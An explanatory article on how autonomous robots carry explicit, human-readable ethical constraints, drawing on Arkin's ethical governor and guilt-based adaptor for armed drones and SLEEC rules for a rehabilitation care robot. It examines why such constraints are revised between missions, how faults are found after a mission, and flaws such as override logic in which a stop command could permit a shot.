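# Updating explicit ethical constraints in autonomous robots between missions

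## What is an explicit ethical constraint, and how does a robot use one?

An autonomous robot is a machine that chooses its own actions once a person has given it a task. Some autonomous robots carry explicit ethical constraints, which are written, machine-readable rules that forbid or require some behaviour on ethical or legal grounds. A military drone might carry a constraint against attacking hospitals, and a care robot might carry one against giving a patient's medical data to a stranger. All the constraints a robot carries at one time make up its constraint set. Because the constraints are written down, people can read them, and can reword or remove any that turn out to be faulty before using the robot again.

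The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced an early and detailed design of this kind. The US Army Research Office funded it with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued that the operator can make an informed decision about using the robot responsibly if every change in the constraint set is explained before the robot starts a new mission and no change that comes from learning takes effect during a mission.

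A mission here is a bounded period of operation that a human authorises before it starts. The operator is the person who decides to deploy the robot and then supervises it. In the 2009 design, a commander approves a list of missions in advance, and the operator picks one and accepts responsibility for it by typing their name. The robot then makes its own decisions within the task. The claim therefore depends heavily on the rules being readable, and some machines with ethical limits don't have readable rules.

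### Implicit and explicit ethics

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor (2009) sorted machines by how ethics enters into what they do. The weakest kind only has ethical consequences, as when a watch helps its owner keep appointments. The strongest kind is the full ethical agent, which has consciousness and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. The distinction that matters for revising rules is between the two kinds in the middle, implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and often caps the daily withdrawal, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules of conduct, which it adjusts or interprets to fit the situation.

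An engineer can change the cap on a cash machine, but has to know where in the program the cap sits, and the program may contain no statement of what the cap is for or whom it protects. In many designs, several parts work together to produce the safe behaviour, so there is no single item to remove. An explicit constraint is a separate item with its own text, so a reviewer can reword it without changing the others. Explicit constraints also help with finding the fault. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the ability to report which constraint stopped an action as an advantage of constraint-based systems.

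Arkin and colleagues kept neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical parts of their robot for much the same reason. The one adaptive part they allowed there, the ethical adaptor, changes the constraint set only in ways a person can inspect.

A robot with explicit constraints is not necessarily an explicit ethical agent. Moor held that such an agent should also work out reasonable resolutions when its principles conflict. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, class an unmanned vehicle with Arkin's rule-checking component as an implicit agent. They argue that if constraints simply remove unethical options, the machine's own autonomy plays no part in its good behaviour, and that a machine is an explicit agent only if nobody can guarantee its compliance. They also reject Moor's practice of looking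 at a machine's internal reasoning, because complex systems are too opaque for it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

This dispute is about agents and does not affect the notion of an explicit constraint, where "explicit" describes how the robot stores the rule. A robot can carry legible rules without having any capacity for ethical judgement. This is probably good for someone who wants to revise the rules, since a careful reader can work out beforehand how a machine that applies its rules mechanically will respond to a new wording.

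### The constraint record

In the Georgia Tech design, a component called the ethical governor applies the constraints. It tests each lethal action that the robot's control software proposes, before the action reaches the motors or weapons. It is named after James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the engine within safe bounds. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the seven fields of the record that holds each constraint and gives an example that protects cultural sites.

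| Field | What it holds | The cultural-site example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (forbids an action) or obligation (requires one) | Prohibition |
| Origin | The body of rules behind the constraint | Laws of war |
| Active flag | Whether the constraint currently applies | Active |
| Short description | A brief label for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Detailed text of the law or order | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
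| Classification | A category that sets the order of evaluation | Absent from the example |
| Logical form | The condition that the governor evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The active flag lets people store a constraint without using it, because an inactive constraint has no effect on the governor. The governor evaluates the constraint's logical form and does not use the origin or the two descriptions, which are there for human readers.

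The words an operator reads and the condition the machine runs are in different fields, and somebody has to keep them in agreement. They differ a little even in the published example. The text protects cultural property from attack, but the logical form is true whenever the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark, so it would also block a strike that left the building unharmed. That may well be a sensible safety margin, but the description doesn't mention it. The record also doesn't specify how close "near" is or which places count as landmarks. Other software supplies both. Arkin and colleagues recognized the risk of mistranslation, and they assigned responsibility both to the people who write the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fight) and to those who turn them into machine-readable form.

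The design stores its constraints in two places. Long-term memory holds the standing constraints, which apply to every mission and come from the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, and from standing rules of engagement. Short-term memory holds the mission constraints, which come from the orders for one mission and apply only to that mission. In the 2012 architecture by Arkin and colleagues, the standing constraints are all prohibitions and every obligation to use force is a mission constraint, so someone must authorize the robot to attack anew for each mission. Operators learn the standing prohibitions in training. Before each mission, they read and accept the obligations one by one in the responsibility advisor, the interface that shows them the constraints.

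The split also affects how long an error lasts. An error in a mission constraint ends with the mission unless somebody copies it into the next set of orders, but an error in a standing constraint stays until someone corrects it. A bad correction to a standing constraint would also affect every later mission.

### How the governor decides

Each time the control software proposes a lethal action, another part of the system turns sensor readings and mission data into simple logical statements, for example that the target is inside the mission area or close to a medical facility. The governor compares these statements with the logical forms of the active constraints. Write $F$ for the active prohibitions and $O$ for the active obligations. A proposed action $a$ passes when

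$$(\forall f \in F:\ f(a)\ \text{is false}) \ \wedge\ (\exists o \in O:\ o(a)\ \text{is true}).$$

The governor first checks whether any prohibition applies to the action. If one does, it suppresses the action and notifies the robot's planning software and the operator. If none does, it checks whether at least one obligation applies. If none applies, it suppresses the action and the robot carries on with its mission. If the action passes both tests, the system checks proportionality by looking for the way of attacking that does the least collateral damage, and does not attack if it finds no acceptable one. The procedure runs only while the robot has authorisation and a human has assumed responsibility, and it requires sufficiently certain identification of the target.

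The second test is more unusual, since a simpler robot could do anything that no rule forbids. Arkin and colleagues concede that permission alone might be enough, but they require an obligation as well because it ties each use of force to a specific order that the operator has read and accepted. Requiring an obligation also helps with a standard complaint about rule-based governors. Nallur points out that designers must choose the rules in advance, so the robot copes badly with situations they did not foresee. Under the two-part test, the robot does not act in a situation that no rule covers. This protection is only partial, because a broadly worded obligation, such as one to engage any enemy convoy, will apply in many situations its author never imagined. In those situations, only a suitable prohibition would stop the robot, and somebody must have thought to write it.

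Under this formula, if the evidence stays fixed, adding a prohibition can only shrink the set of actions that pass these two tests, and adding an obligation can only enlarge it. Deleting either one has the opposite effect.

The Georgia Tech group demonstrated the procedure in a simulation based on a real event. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, inside an area where its orders call for attacks. The researchers had set the control software to propose an attack on any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. The mission's obligation to engage is true, but so are both conditions of the cultural-site prohibition, because the target has been identified and the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Since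 one true prohibition is enough to block an attack, the governor suppresses it without checking the obligation, and the planning software receives a report of which constraint was responsible. In a companion case with an enemy convoy, an obligation is true and no prohibition is, so the governor lets the attack proceed, though only from a position that spares a nearby hospital.

These demonstrations show that the logic works as its designers intended when its inputs are correct, which is a large assumption. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expected machines to surpass humans at it eventually. Nallur also doubts the proportionality step, writing that no known governor could make the inference it requires. A robot with a governor may therefore do something wrong because its information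 about the situation is incorrect, even if the constraint is sound.

### A civil counterpart: rules with exceptions

Arkin and colleagues believed their design would also work in homes and health care, though they thought those settings would need deontic logic, a more elaborate logic of duty and permission. Later work on civilian robots uses a simpler format called a SLEEC rule, which is a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rule with a default response and a list of exceptions.

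The default has the form "if $C_0$, then $O_0$", where $C_0$ is a condition and $O_0$ is the robot's response to it. Exceptions, called hedge clauses, open with "unless" and pair a further condition with the response that replaces the default when that condition holds: $C_1$ with $O_1$, $C_2$ with $O_2$, and so on. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes keep to their exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. A rule can have a scope, such as training time or mealtime, that limits when it applies, much as the active flag does in the governor's record.

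Later hedge clauses take priority over earlier ones, but a later clause applies only if every condition before it is also true. Formally, response $O_i$ applies when all the conditions from $C_0$ to $C_i$ hold and the next one, $C_{i+1}$, does not.

One of the nine rules covers a patient who has stopped moving during a training session. By default the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise. The first hedge clause applies if the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, and the robot then offers encouragement. The second applies if it has already done so, and it then puts a question on its screen, where the patient can choose, for instance, a longer rest. The third applies if the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case the robot announces that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse. Working through the formula gives these results for a patient who is not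 exercising:

| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | No | Next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encouragement |
| Yes | Yes | No | Question on the screen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Session suspended, nurse alerted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encouragement |
| No | Either | Yes | Next exercise after one minute |

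The last two rows look wrong. A patient who stops early because of a physical problem first gets encouragement, and one who has the problem after finishing the set gets another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order of the clauses as proportionate because it avoids needless interruptions and helps the robot distinguish a lack of motivation from a real physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe physical problems, outside these rules. This division is reasonable if that software does catch such cases, but a nurse who read only the rule could easily think that any physical problem brings help.

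SLEEC rules also differ from the governor's constraints in how people revise them. In the governor, an exception to an obligation is a separate prohibition, so people can add one without changing the obligation. In a SLEEC rule, the exceptions form a chain, so inserting a new hedge clause in the middle adds both a response and a condition that must hold before any later clause can apply.

Neither format protects people from a bad rule. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 simulated test cases, and their software chose the response the rules prescribed in every one. But the expected answers came from those same rules, so the robot could pass every test and still show the next exercise to a patient who needed a nurse.

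## Why change the constraints only between missions?

The 2009 design by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan allows no correction from the robot's own learning until the mission is over, even if someone notices a mistake earlier, such as the robot showing the next exercise to a patient who needs a nurse. The reason concerns who can fairly take the blame when a machine causes harm.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes this control from the manufacturer to the operator. It lists what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who switches the machine on knows what to expect and accepts responsibility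 for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, if a candle burns normally and the house catches fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

This arrangement no longer works when a machine learns on the job. Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can improve its own gait. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The parents could not have foreseen this, and neither could the manufacturer, because the dog learned to gallop after it left the factory. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which a machine has caused harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

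How easily people can inspect and correct what a machine has learned depends on how the machine stores it. A symbolic program keeps its facts and rules as separate statements, which people can inspect and correct. A neural network spreads its knowledge across the strengths of many connections, so people can test it with examples but can't look up what it contains or, more importantly for Matthias, what is missing. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error in its working environment, makes even the tests unreliable because the network keeps changing after them.

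Matthias thought that useful machines would have to learn during operation and would make mistakes while doing so. In one of his examples, the sixteen elevators in an office tower should learn to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and stop doing so afterwards. He expected society to want such machines despite their mistakes, and so to need new ways of dealing with the responsibility gap.

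### The reply in three premises

Arkin and colleagues cited this argument in 2009 and replied that a robot's ethical rules can stay on the symbolic side of Matthias's distinction. Their reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every change to the ethical part of the robot is a change to its explicit constraints, which are symbolic, so people can inspect it.
2. The operator receives an explanation of every such change before the robot starts a new mission.
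3. No change that comes from learning occurs during a mission.
4. Therefore, the operator can make an informed decision about using the robot responsibly.

In Matthias's terms, the constraint set replaces the operating manual. If the first two premises hold, the operator has an accurate manual, and if the third also holds, the manual stays accurate until the robot returns.

Operators should learn of a change before launch, when they can still refuse to send the robot if they dislike it. An operator who learns of it during the mission has already committed the robot and may have only seconds to react. Matthias noted that people can't supervise a machine in real time when it is much faster or better informed than they are, so a live feed of rule changes would be a poor substitute for an explanation beforehand. If one operator hands a long mission over to another, the second operator needs the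 same explanation, even though the robot is not starting a new mission.

The third premise rules out only changes "due to learning", so a person could still step in. "Learning" could mean either learning that alters the constraints or learning anywhere in the robot. The ban on neural networks covers only the ethical components, so perception software could still learn, which is a problem for the first premise.

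### Learned perception under a fixed rule

Whether a prohibition blocks an action depends on both its logical form and the statements that the perception software passes to the governor. An operator who reads the constraint learns only its logical form. If engineers retrain the perception software, it may pass different statements in the same situation, so the robot may behave differently even though the wording of its rules has not changed.

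The cultural-site prohibition stopped the simulated attack on a funeral. If engineers retrained the software that recognises landmarks, the new version could be better overall but miss cemeteries without upright headstones. The prohibition would still be active and its wording unchanged, so the responsibility advisor, which shows the operator any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, would show none. But the robot might now attack a funeral that it would have spared a month earlier.

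If the third premise covers all learning, this can't happen during a mission. It can still happen between missions, and an operator would learn nothing from a list of altered network weights. A partial remedy would be to treat new perception software as a revision in its own right. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and show the operator every scene in which the governor's decision changes. This would show the effects of the change, but only in recorded situations.

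Rules for civilian robots also depend on perception, but some of the conditions that trigger them are written in the rules themselves. The rule model for De Sanctis and colleagues' rehabilitation robot states that a room is too warm at 26 degrees Celsius, so a nurse could easily review a change to 28 degrees. However, the robot counts exercise repetitions using a camera and motion recognition software. If an update made that software count half-finished squats as complete, the robot would encourage patients less often, and nobody could find out why by reading the rules.

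### A governor with a network inside

Some recent designs put a neural network in the governor itself. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combined a network with an explicit formula to supervise a simulated robot arm. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further on short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It takes a text description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability $p$ that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

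$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,\bigl(1-\max(p,\,1-p)\bigr) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p,\,1-p)$$

The second term is larger when the network is less certain, and the third measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If $R$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

An operator could understand a change to the threshold or the three coefficients, but not a change to the network's weights, and nearly all of the ethical judgement happens in the network. With only two classes, the second and third terms of the formula depend on $p$ alone, and $R$ always rises when $p$ rises, so comparing $R$ with $\tau$ is the same as comparing $p$ with some other fixed cut-off. The threshold and coefficients therefore determine how cautious the governor is, while the network alone determines which tasks rank as more dangerous than others.

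The network also made many mistakes, passing 419 of 1,285 unsafe cases (about a third) and flagging 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Retraining might well reduce these numbers, but it could also cause new mistakes in cases the old version got right. Keeping the weights fixed during each mission would satisfy the third premise of the 2009 argument but not the first, because the operator still could not inspect what had changed since the previous mission.

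### The cost of waiting

Even if all the rules are readable, fixing them for the length of a mission means that a known fault stays active until the robot returns. How much this matters depends on the kind of fault and on whether the robot can safely do nothing.

An armed drone can usually hold its fire until a faulty constraint is corrected. Suppose a mission constraint obliges it to attack a class of vehicle, and troops on the ground report that the class includes ambulances. The constraint can't be corrected until the mission ends, but the operator can immediately stop the drone from firing. The mission suffers, but the faulty rule doesn't kill anyone. If the constraint is too strict, the drone holds its fire when it should act, and soldiers who were relying on it could die. Arkin and colleagues clearly preferred this error to attacking when the drone should hold its fire.

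A care robot can cause harm by not acting. Under one rule in the rehabilitation centre, if patients are not ready for a meal, the robot reminds them to eat by default. Hedge clauses make exceptions for a patient who is asleep, then for one in REM sleep, and then for one at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case the robot alerts a nurse. Each clause applies only if the previous one does, so the robot alerts a nurse only if the at-risk patient is in REM sleep. An at-risk patient who is awake gets only a reminder.

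Suppose a nurse notices this at lunch on Monday. Switching the robot off would remove the faulty rule, but also every reminder and alert that works properly. If the centre revises its rules weekly, the fault could last for another seven lunches. If it revises them every night, the fault could be gone by Tuesday, provided people can write and check the correction in time. Waiting for the end of a mission is therefore much easier to defend when missions are short.

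### Tightening at once, loosening later

In the Georgia Tech design, the robot may restrict itself further during a mission, but it may never give itself more freedom. This reduces the downside of waiting until the mission ends to change the constraints.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's work, Briggs (2010) describes the ethical adaptor's two functions as restriction while the robot is running and reflection after the action. During the mission, the adaptor keeps a score of the harm the robot has caused and switches off groups of weapons as the score rises, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and colleagues designed the score so that it can't fall during a mission. The weapons stay off until an after-action review, unless an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility for it. A drone with all its weapons switched off can still carry out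 reconnaissance.

This is compatible with the third premise if the operator knows before launch how the adaptor will respond, since the text of the constraint set doesn't change. There is also a more general reason why tightening needs less scrutiny. Let $A_0$ be the set of actions that the robot may take at launch, given some fixed evidence, and let $A_t$ be the set at a later time $t$. Disabling weapons only removes actions, so

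$$A_t \subseteq A_0.$$

If the constraints are only tightened during a mission, the robot can't gain permission to do anything that was forbidden when the operator accepted the mission. Loosening them could permit an action that the operator never considered. However, tightening can still have consequences the operator didn't expect. A drone that can no longer use its guided bombs may use a gun instead, and the operator might have expected it to use the gun only rarely.

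The design applies the same asymmetry to human overrides. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Arkin compared this control to a big red button when speaking to *Communications of the ACM*. Two authorised people must confirm before the robot can take a shot that the governor has blocked, and neither confirmation may come from the robot. The operator must also acknowledge each constraint that the shot would violate, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the robot can err only by not firing.

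One detail of the published logic could defeat this purpose. The design combines the governor's decision $g$ and the operator's override $v$ with an exclusive "or", written $g \oplus v$, so an override always reverses the governor. Suppose the governor permits a shot ($g=1$) and the operator presses stop ($v=1$). The result is $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, and the robot holds its fire. But the governor rechecks the constraints on every cycle. If it then detects a protected site and withdraws permission while the override is still set, the result becomes $0 \oplus 1 = 1$, and the stop command now permits the shot. A safer design would use separate signals for stopping, $s$, and for releasing a blocked weapon, $r$, and would give stopping priority:

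$$\text{permission} = (g \vee r) \wedge \neg s.$$

The asymmetry is harder to apply to a care robot, because many of its rules prescribe a response. Replacing "show the next exercise" with "alert the nurse" neither tightens nor loosens a constraint. Even a new prohibition may be dangerous. The rehabilitation robot shares medical data with authorised people if the patient has consented, and a mid-shift ban on all sharing would keep glucose readings from the patient's doctor. Designers would have to decide one by one which temporary changes to such rules are safe.

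### Finding a gap in continuous work

A drone's mission ends when it lands, but a care robot may work every day for years. Its constraints may also need revising more often. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) expected that robots in homes and offices would probably have to learn general rules of behaviour from experience. If authorisation is still to be given mission by mission, somebody has to decide where one mission ends and the next begins.

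Seven of the nine rules from De Sanctis and colleagues apply only at certain times, which suggests that people could change each one when it doesn't apply. For example, they could change a mealtime rule during a training session without altering anything the robot is doing. But the other two rules, which cover requests for a patient's data and requests for food between meals, apply at all times, so the robot must pause everything it does for people to change them safely.

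Charging overnight provides such a pause, but there may be nobody available to read the changes. At a change of nursing shift, the incoming nurse is about to take over responsibility for the patients and already expects to hear what is new. Combining the two seems best. Staff could load a revision while the robot is charging, and the robot would stay out of service until the incoming nurse had read and accepted it. Each shift would then count as one mission.

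The drawback is that short missions need many authorisations. Three shifts a day means more than a thousand a year, and people who see the same screen that often are likely to stop reading it. It would help if the screen listed only what has changed and asked only for a brief confirmation when nothing has.

### Changing the rules while the robot runs

SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built for the rehabilitation robot, would let people change the rules without waiting for a mission to end. It runs the rules as a formal model on a separate server, and people can upload a new model while the system is operating. They don't have to modify the rest of the enforcement software or the robot's ordinary mission software.

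The case for changing the constraints during a mission is fairly strong. A robot may move from a hospital to a restaurant, or meet a patient whose values differ from those its rules assume, and the authors want the rules to follow such changes. A correction made during a shift could protect the next patient. In the authors' process, experts revise the written rules and check the formal model for errors and conflicts before the upload. People can read such a change, and because it doesn't come from learning, it doesn't violate the third premise as worded.

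Many changes of context don't need a new rule. The rules already include one exception for patients who prefer to exercise in silence and another for those who care about privacy. When a new patient has one of these preferences, the robot can respond differently under the same rules, and the operator can read about both responses in advance. Revising the rules during a mission is needed only for situations that the rule writers did not anticipate, and a hurried revision is most likely to be wrong in those situations.

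Changing the rules during a mission is also technically difficult. De Sanctis and colleagues write that a system must be in a quiescent state before it can safely change its behaviour, meaning a stable condition in which a change won't disrupt something the system is in the middle of doing. Under the mealtime rule, for example, the robot has five minutes to gently wake a sleeping patient, and must alert a nurse if it fails. If a new rule model replaces the old one after three minutes and doesn't carry over the countdown, the robot may never alert the nurse. If the old countdown keeps running, the robot may carry out a response that the new rules no longer contain. The same problem arises if the rules change while the robot is waiting for a patient to answer a question.

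A safe moment for a change is therefore one with no response in progress, no countdown running and no unanswered question. The authors require this for changes in behaviour, but they don't say that the upload itself waits for such a moment. They loaded each rule model before running its test cases, so their results don't show what happens when the rules change during a response.

Live revision thus needs a gap too, although it may last only a few seconds. Software can swap models in that time, but a nurse can't read a revised rule, consider what it means for the patients and decide whether to keep using the robot. The upload could meet the second premise if the new model stayed inactive until the operator had read and accepted it, and then took effect at the next quiescent moment. Meanwhile, the robot could keep working under its old rules, unless the fault was serious enough to take it out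 of service.

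## How can a robot tell after a mission that its constraints fell short?

To notice a faulty constraint, a reviewer has to know what happened to the rehabilitation robot's patients as well as whether the robot obeyed its constraints. The robot could follow its mealtime rule perfectly and still leave an at-risk patient without a nurse.

The ethical adaptor, which Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed at Georgia Tech, collects this kind of information for an armed robot. It compares predicted harm with observed harm, takes in criticism from people, and raises a variable that its designers call guilt. Arkin and colleagues explain that this guilt is only a number and that the robot doesn't feel anything. They chose guilt over shame because guilt concerns a particular act, which an agent can avoid repeating, while shame concerns the agent as a whole.

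### From unexpected harm to a number

Before the robot fires, the ethical governor estimates the collateral damage. After each weapon release, the robot estimates the damage again, this time from its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. Both estimates cover friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties and damage to civilian buildings. Write $\hat d_i$ for the predicted damage of type $i$ and $d_i$ for the observed damage. The adaptor raises guilt when

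$$d_i - \hat d_i > t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is a tolerance that the designers set. With a tolerance of zero for noncombatant casualties, every unexpected casualty counts.

The size of the increase comes from a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation. Arkin and Ulam took over its main expression but used it to calculate an amount of guilt:

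$$\text{Guilt}_{ij} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i), \qquad \beta_j = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \sigma_k\,\beta_{jk} + \tau.$$

In this formula, $i$ stands for the robot and $j$ for the incident. The other symbols are:

- $\beta_j$, the total power of the incident to produce guilt
- $\beta_{jk}$, the amount of harm of kind $k$, and $\sigma_k$, the weight of that kind
- $\tau$, an amount that comes from operator input, such as criticism
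- $\theta_i$, a guilt threshold that people set for the robot at the start of the mission
- $a_j$, a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important

Arkin and colleagues used these weights in their demonstration:

| Kind of harm | Weight $\sigma_k$ |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
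| Civilian structural damage beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

Military necessity is how much destroying the target matters to the mission. The researchers say they chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders for a proof of concept.

The adaptor adds the guilt from each incident to a running total, which can only rise during a mission. Each class of weapons has its own threshold, and the adaptor switches off a class when the total reaches that threshold. At the maximum total, it switches off every class.

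If an incident's $\beta_j$ is smaller than the threshold $\theta_i$, the formula gives a negative number, so the software would have to treat the result as zero to keep the total from falling. A long series of small incidents, each just below the threshold, would then add nothing to the total. A reviewer might care a great deal about such a series, since a slightly wrong constraint would probably produce one.

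### A worked example

In the published demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where its orders call for attacks on enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. In the first zone it bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops nearby then find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot itself detects that a civilian building is badly damaged. The mission is of medium importance, so $a_j = 0.75$, and the increase is

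$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75.$$

The guilt total of 57.75, out of a maximum of 100, is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. In the second zone the helicopter has to use missiles, which cause more unexpected civilian casualties. Guilt then reaches the maximum, and the adaptor switches off the remaining weapons.

The calculation leaves out the threshold $\theta_i$, which amounts to setting it to zero. A threshold of 20 would have reduced the result to 42.75. The calculation also leaves out $\tau$, presumably because no operator had criticised the robot.

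The published sum also contains a term for friendly casualties, $0 \times \infty$, which has no defined value. The researchers clearly mean it to be zero, and their prototype must treat it that way, since it did switch the weapons off. But copying the formula literally into code could be dangerous, because the adaptor would never disable anything. In standard floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity gives "not a number", and testing whether that is greater than a threshold always gives "false".

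The third row of the table is also odd. The paper defines this component as the number of noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows, but the example enters 1 for two deaths because the researchers treat the error as an underestimate of "a single magnitude". If the target's importance allowed no deaths and the adaptor counted both, the increase would be $0.75 \times (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25$, almost the maximum after one strike. A reviewer can't interpret the increase without knowing how the adaptor counted casualties.

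The example also depends on the troops who found the bodies. Without them, the robot would have known only about the building, and guilt would have risen by 18.75. This is a serious limitation, since a robot that fails to see people before a strike may well fail to see them afterwards.

### Faults that barely raise guilt

Harm that the robot correctly predicts adds little to its guilt. On a mission of medium importance, ten noncombatant deaths that the governor foresaw, and that the target's importance allowed, would add at most 7.5. It would take 134 such deaths to reach the maximum. Guilt therefore mostly measures harm the robot did not predict, which is useful for detecting a bad damage model. But a constraint that is too permissive can cause deaths that the robot did predict, and a reviewer of the constraint set most needs to know about those.

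Guilt also falls short on important missions. Under the demonstration's scaling factors, the same strike produces these increases:

| Military necessity of the mission | $a_j$ | Guilt from the same strike |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 |

Military necessity enters the calculation twice. It determines how much harm is acceptable before the two heavily weighted components start to count, and $a_j$ then discounts what is left. The discount can be justified while the robot is in the field, because losing a weapon matters more when the mission is more important. It makes much less sense for deciding whether a constraint needs revising, since two unexpected deaths are the same evidence about the constraint whatever the mission was for. Designers could easily fix this by storing the unscaled $\beta_j$ for the reviewers and using $a_j$ only to decide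 which weapons to switch off.

Some faults in the constraints do not change the robot's guilt total. The robot assesses itself only after using lethal force, so a prohibition that wrongly stops it from defending soldiers has no effect on the total unless somebody complains. A strike close to a clinic that hurts nobody may also have no effect, even though the constraint that permitted it could allow a disaster next time. A care robot often fails by not acting, so a design that waits for the robot to do something harmful would miss many of its failures.

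### Finding the part that failed

A total of 57.75 tells reviewers that something went wrong, but not what. The two deaths in the example are compatible with several explanations, each of which calls for a different repair:

| Possible fault | How it could have caused the deaths | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot didn't detect the two people | Better sensors or recognition software |
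| Prediction | It detected them but underestimated the blast | A better damage model |
| Weapon | The bomb landed off target | Maintenance |
| Mission orders | The attack zone included an inhabited street | A narrower obligation |
| Standing constraints | No prohibition covered strikes this close to homes | A new or revised prohibition |

Because the governor applies its rules mechanically, reviewers could separate some of these explanations by running it again with the same constraints and the facts reconstructed as well as they can, including the two people and the true size of the blast. If it now blocked the strike, the constraints were probably adequate and the robot's information was wrong. If it still permitted the strike, the constraints allowed the harm even with correct facts, and people would have to decide whether that was acceptable. The test can't account for a relevant fact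 that the governor has no way to represent, such as a street market that opens once a week. Reviewers would need to add that condition before any constraint could use it.

Accident investigators reason in a similar way. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes bringing the practices of air and rail investigation to robots that work among people. Investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and what to change so that it doesn't happen again. For the question of why, the paper recommends why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of causes and check each link by asking whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one.

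In their fictional case, an elderly woman named Rose falls in her kitchen while her care robot wanders about without raising the alarm. The robot was too far away to hear her. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Its wireless link to the home's other sensors kept failing, and Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which relied on the same link anyway.

In this case, testing one change at a time could mislead reviewers. Working sensors alone would not have brought help, because the link the robot needed to call anyone had also failed. A careless reviewer could conclude that the sensors didn't matter. The same can happen with a strike in which the robot fails to detect some people and its constraints are also too loose. Correcting either fault alone might not prevent the deaths, so reviewers have to test the corrections together as well as separately.

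The investigators in the story make six recommendations. Only two look like changes to rules: the robot should alert an engineer, not Rose, when its connection fails, and it should remind her to wear the bracelet. The others concern communications equipment, microphones and cleaning. The case is invented, so the proportion isn't evidence of how often rules cause the harm. But it suggests that a system which responded to every harmful outcome with a new prohibition would often fix the wrong thing. A prohibition might still be sensible as a stopgap, for instance if commanders banned strikes near homes until engineers had improved the sensors. Reviewers should then record why the ban exists, or it may outlast the problem.

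### The step nobody seems to have built

The adaptor's designers intended after-action reflection to examine what had caused the guilt during a mission. Its findings could lead to new prohibitions for later missions. In their 2012 overview, Arkin and colleagues say that this component is part of the design but "remains to be implemented".

The project had formally ended by then. Its final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), states that the group had completed all its goals. It lists the governor, the responsibility advisor and the guilt mechanism as implemented, and doesn't mention after-action reflection. This omission is consistent with the claim of completion, because the project's stated goals were to survey opinion on lethal robots and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. Neither goal required the robot to propose improvements to that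 code.

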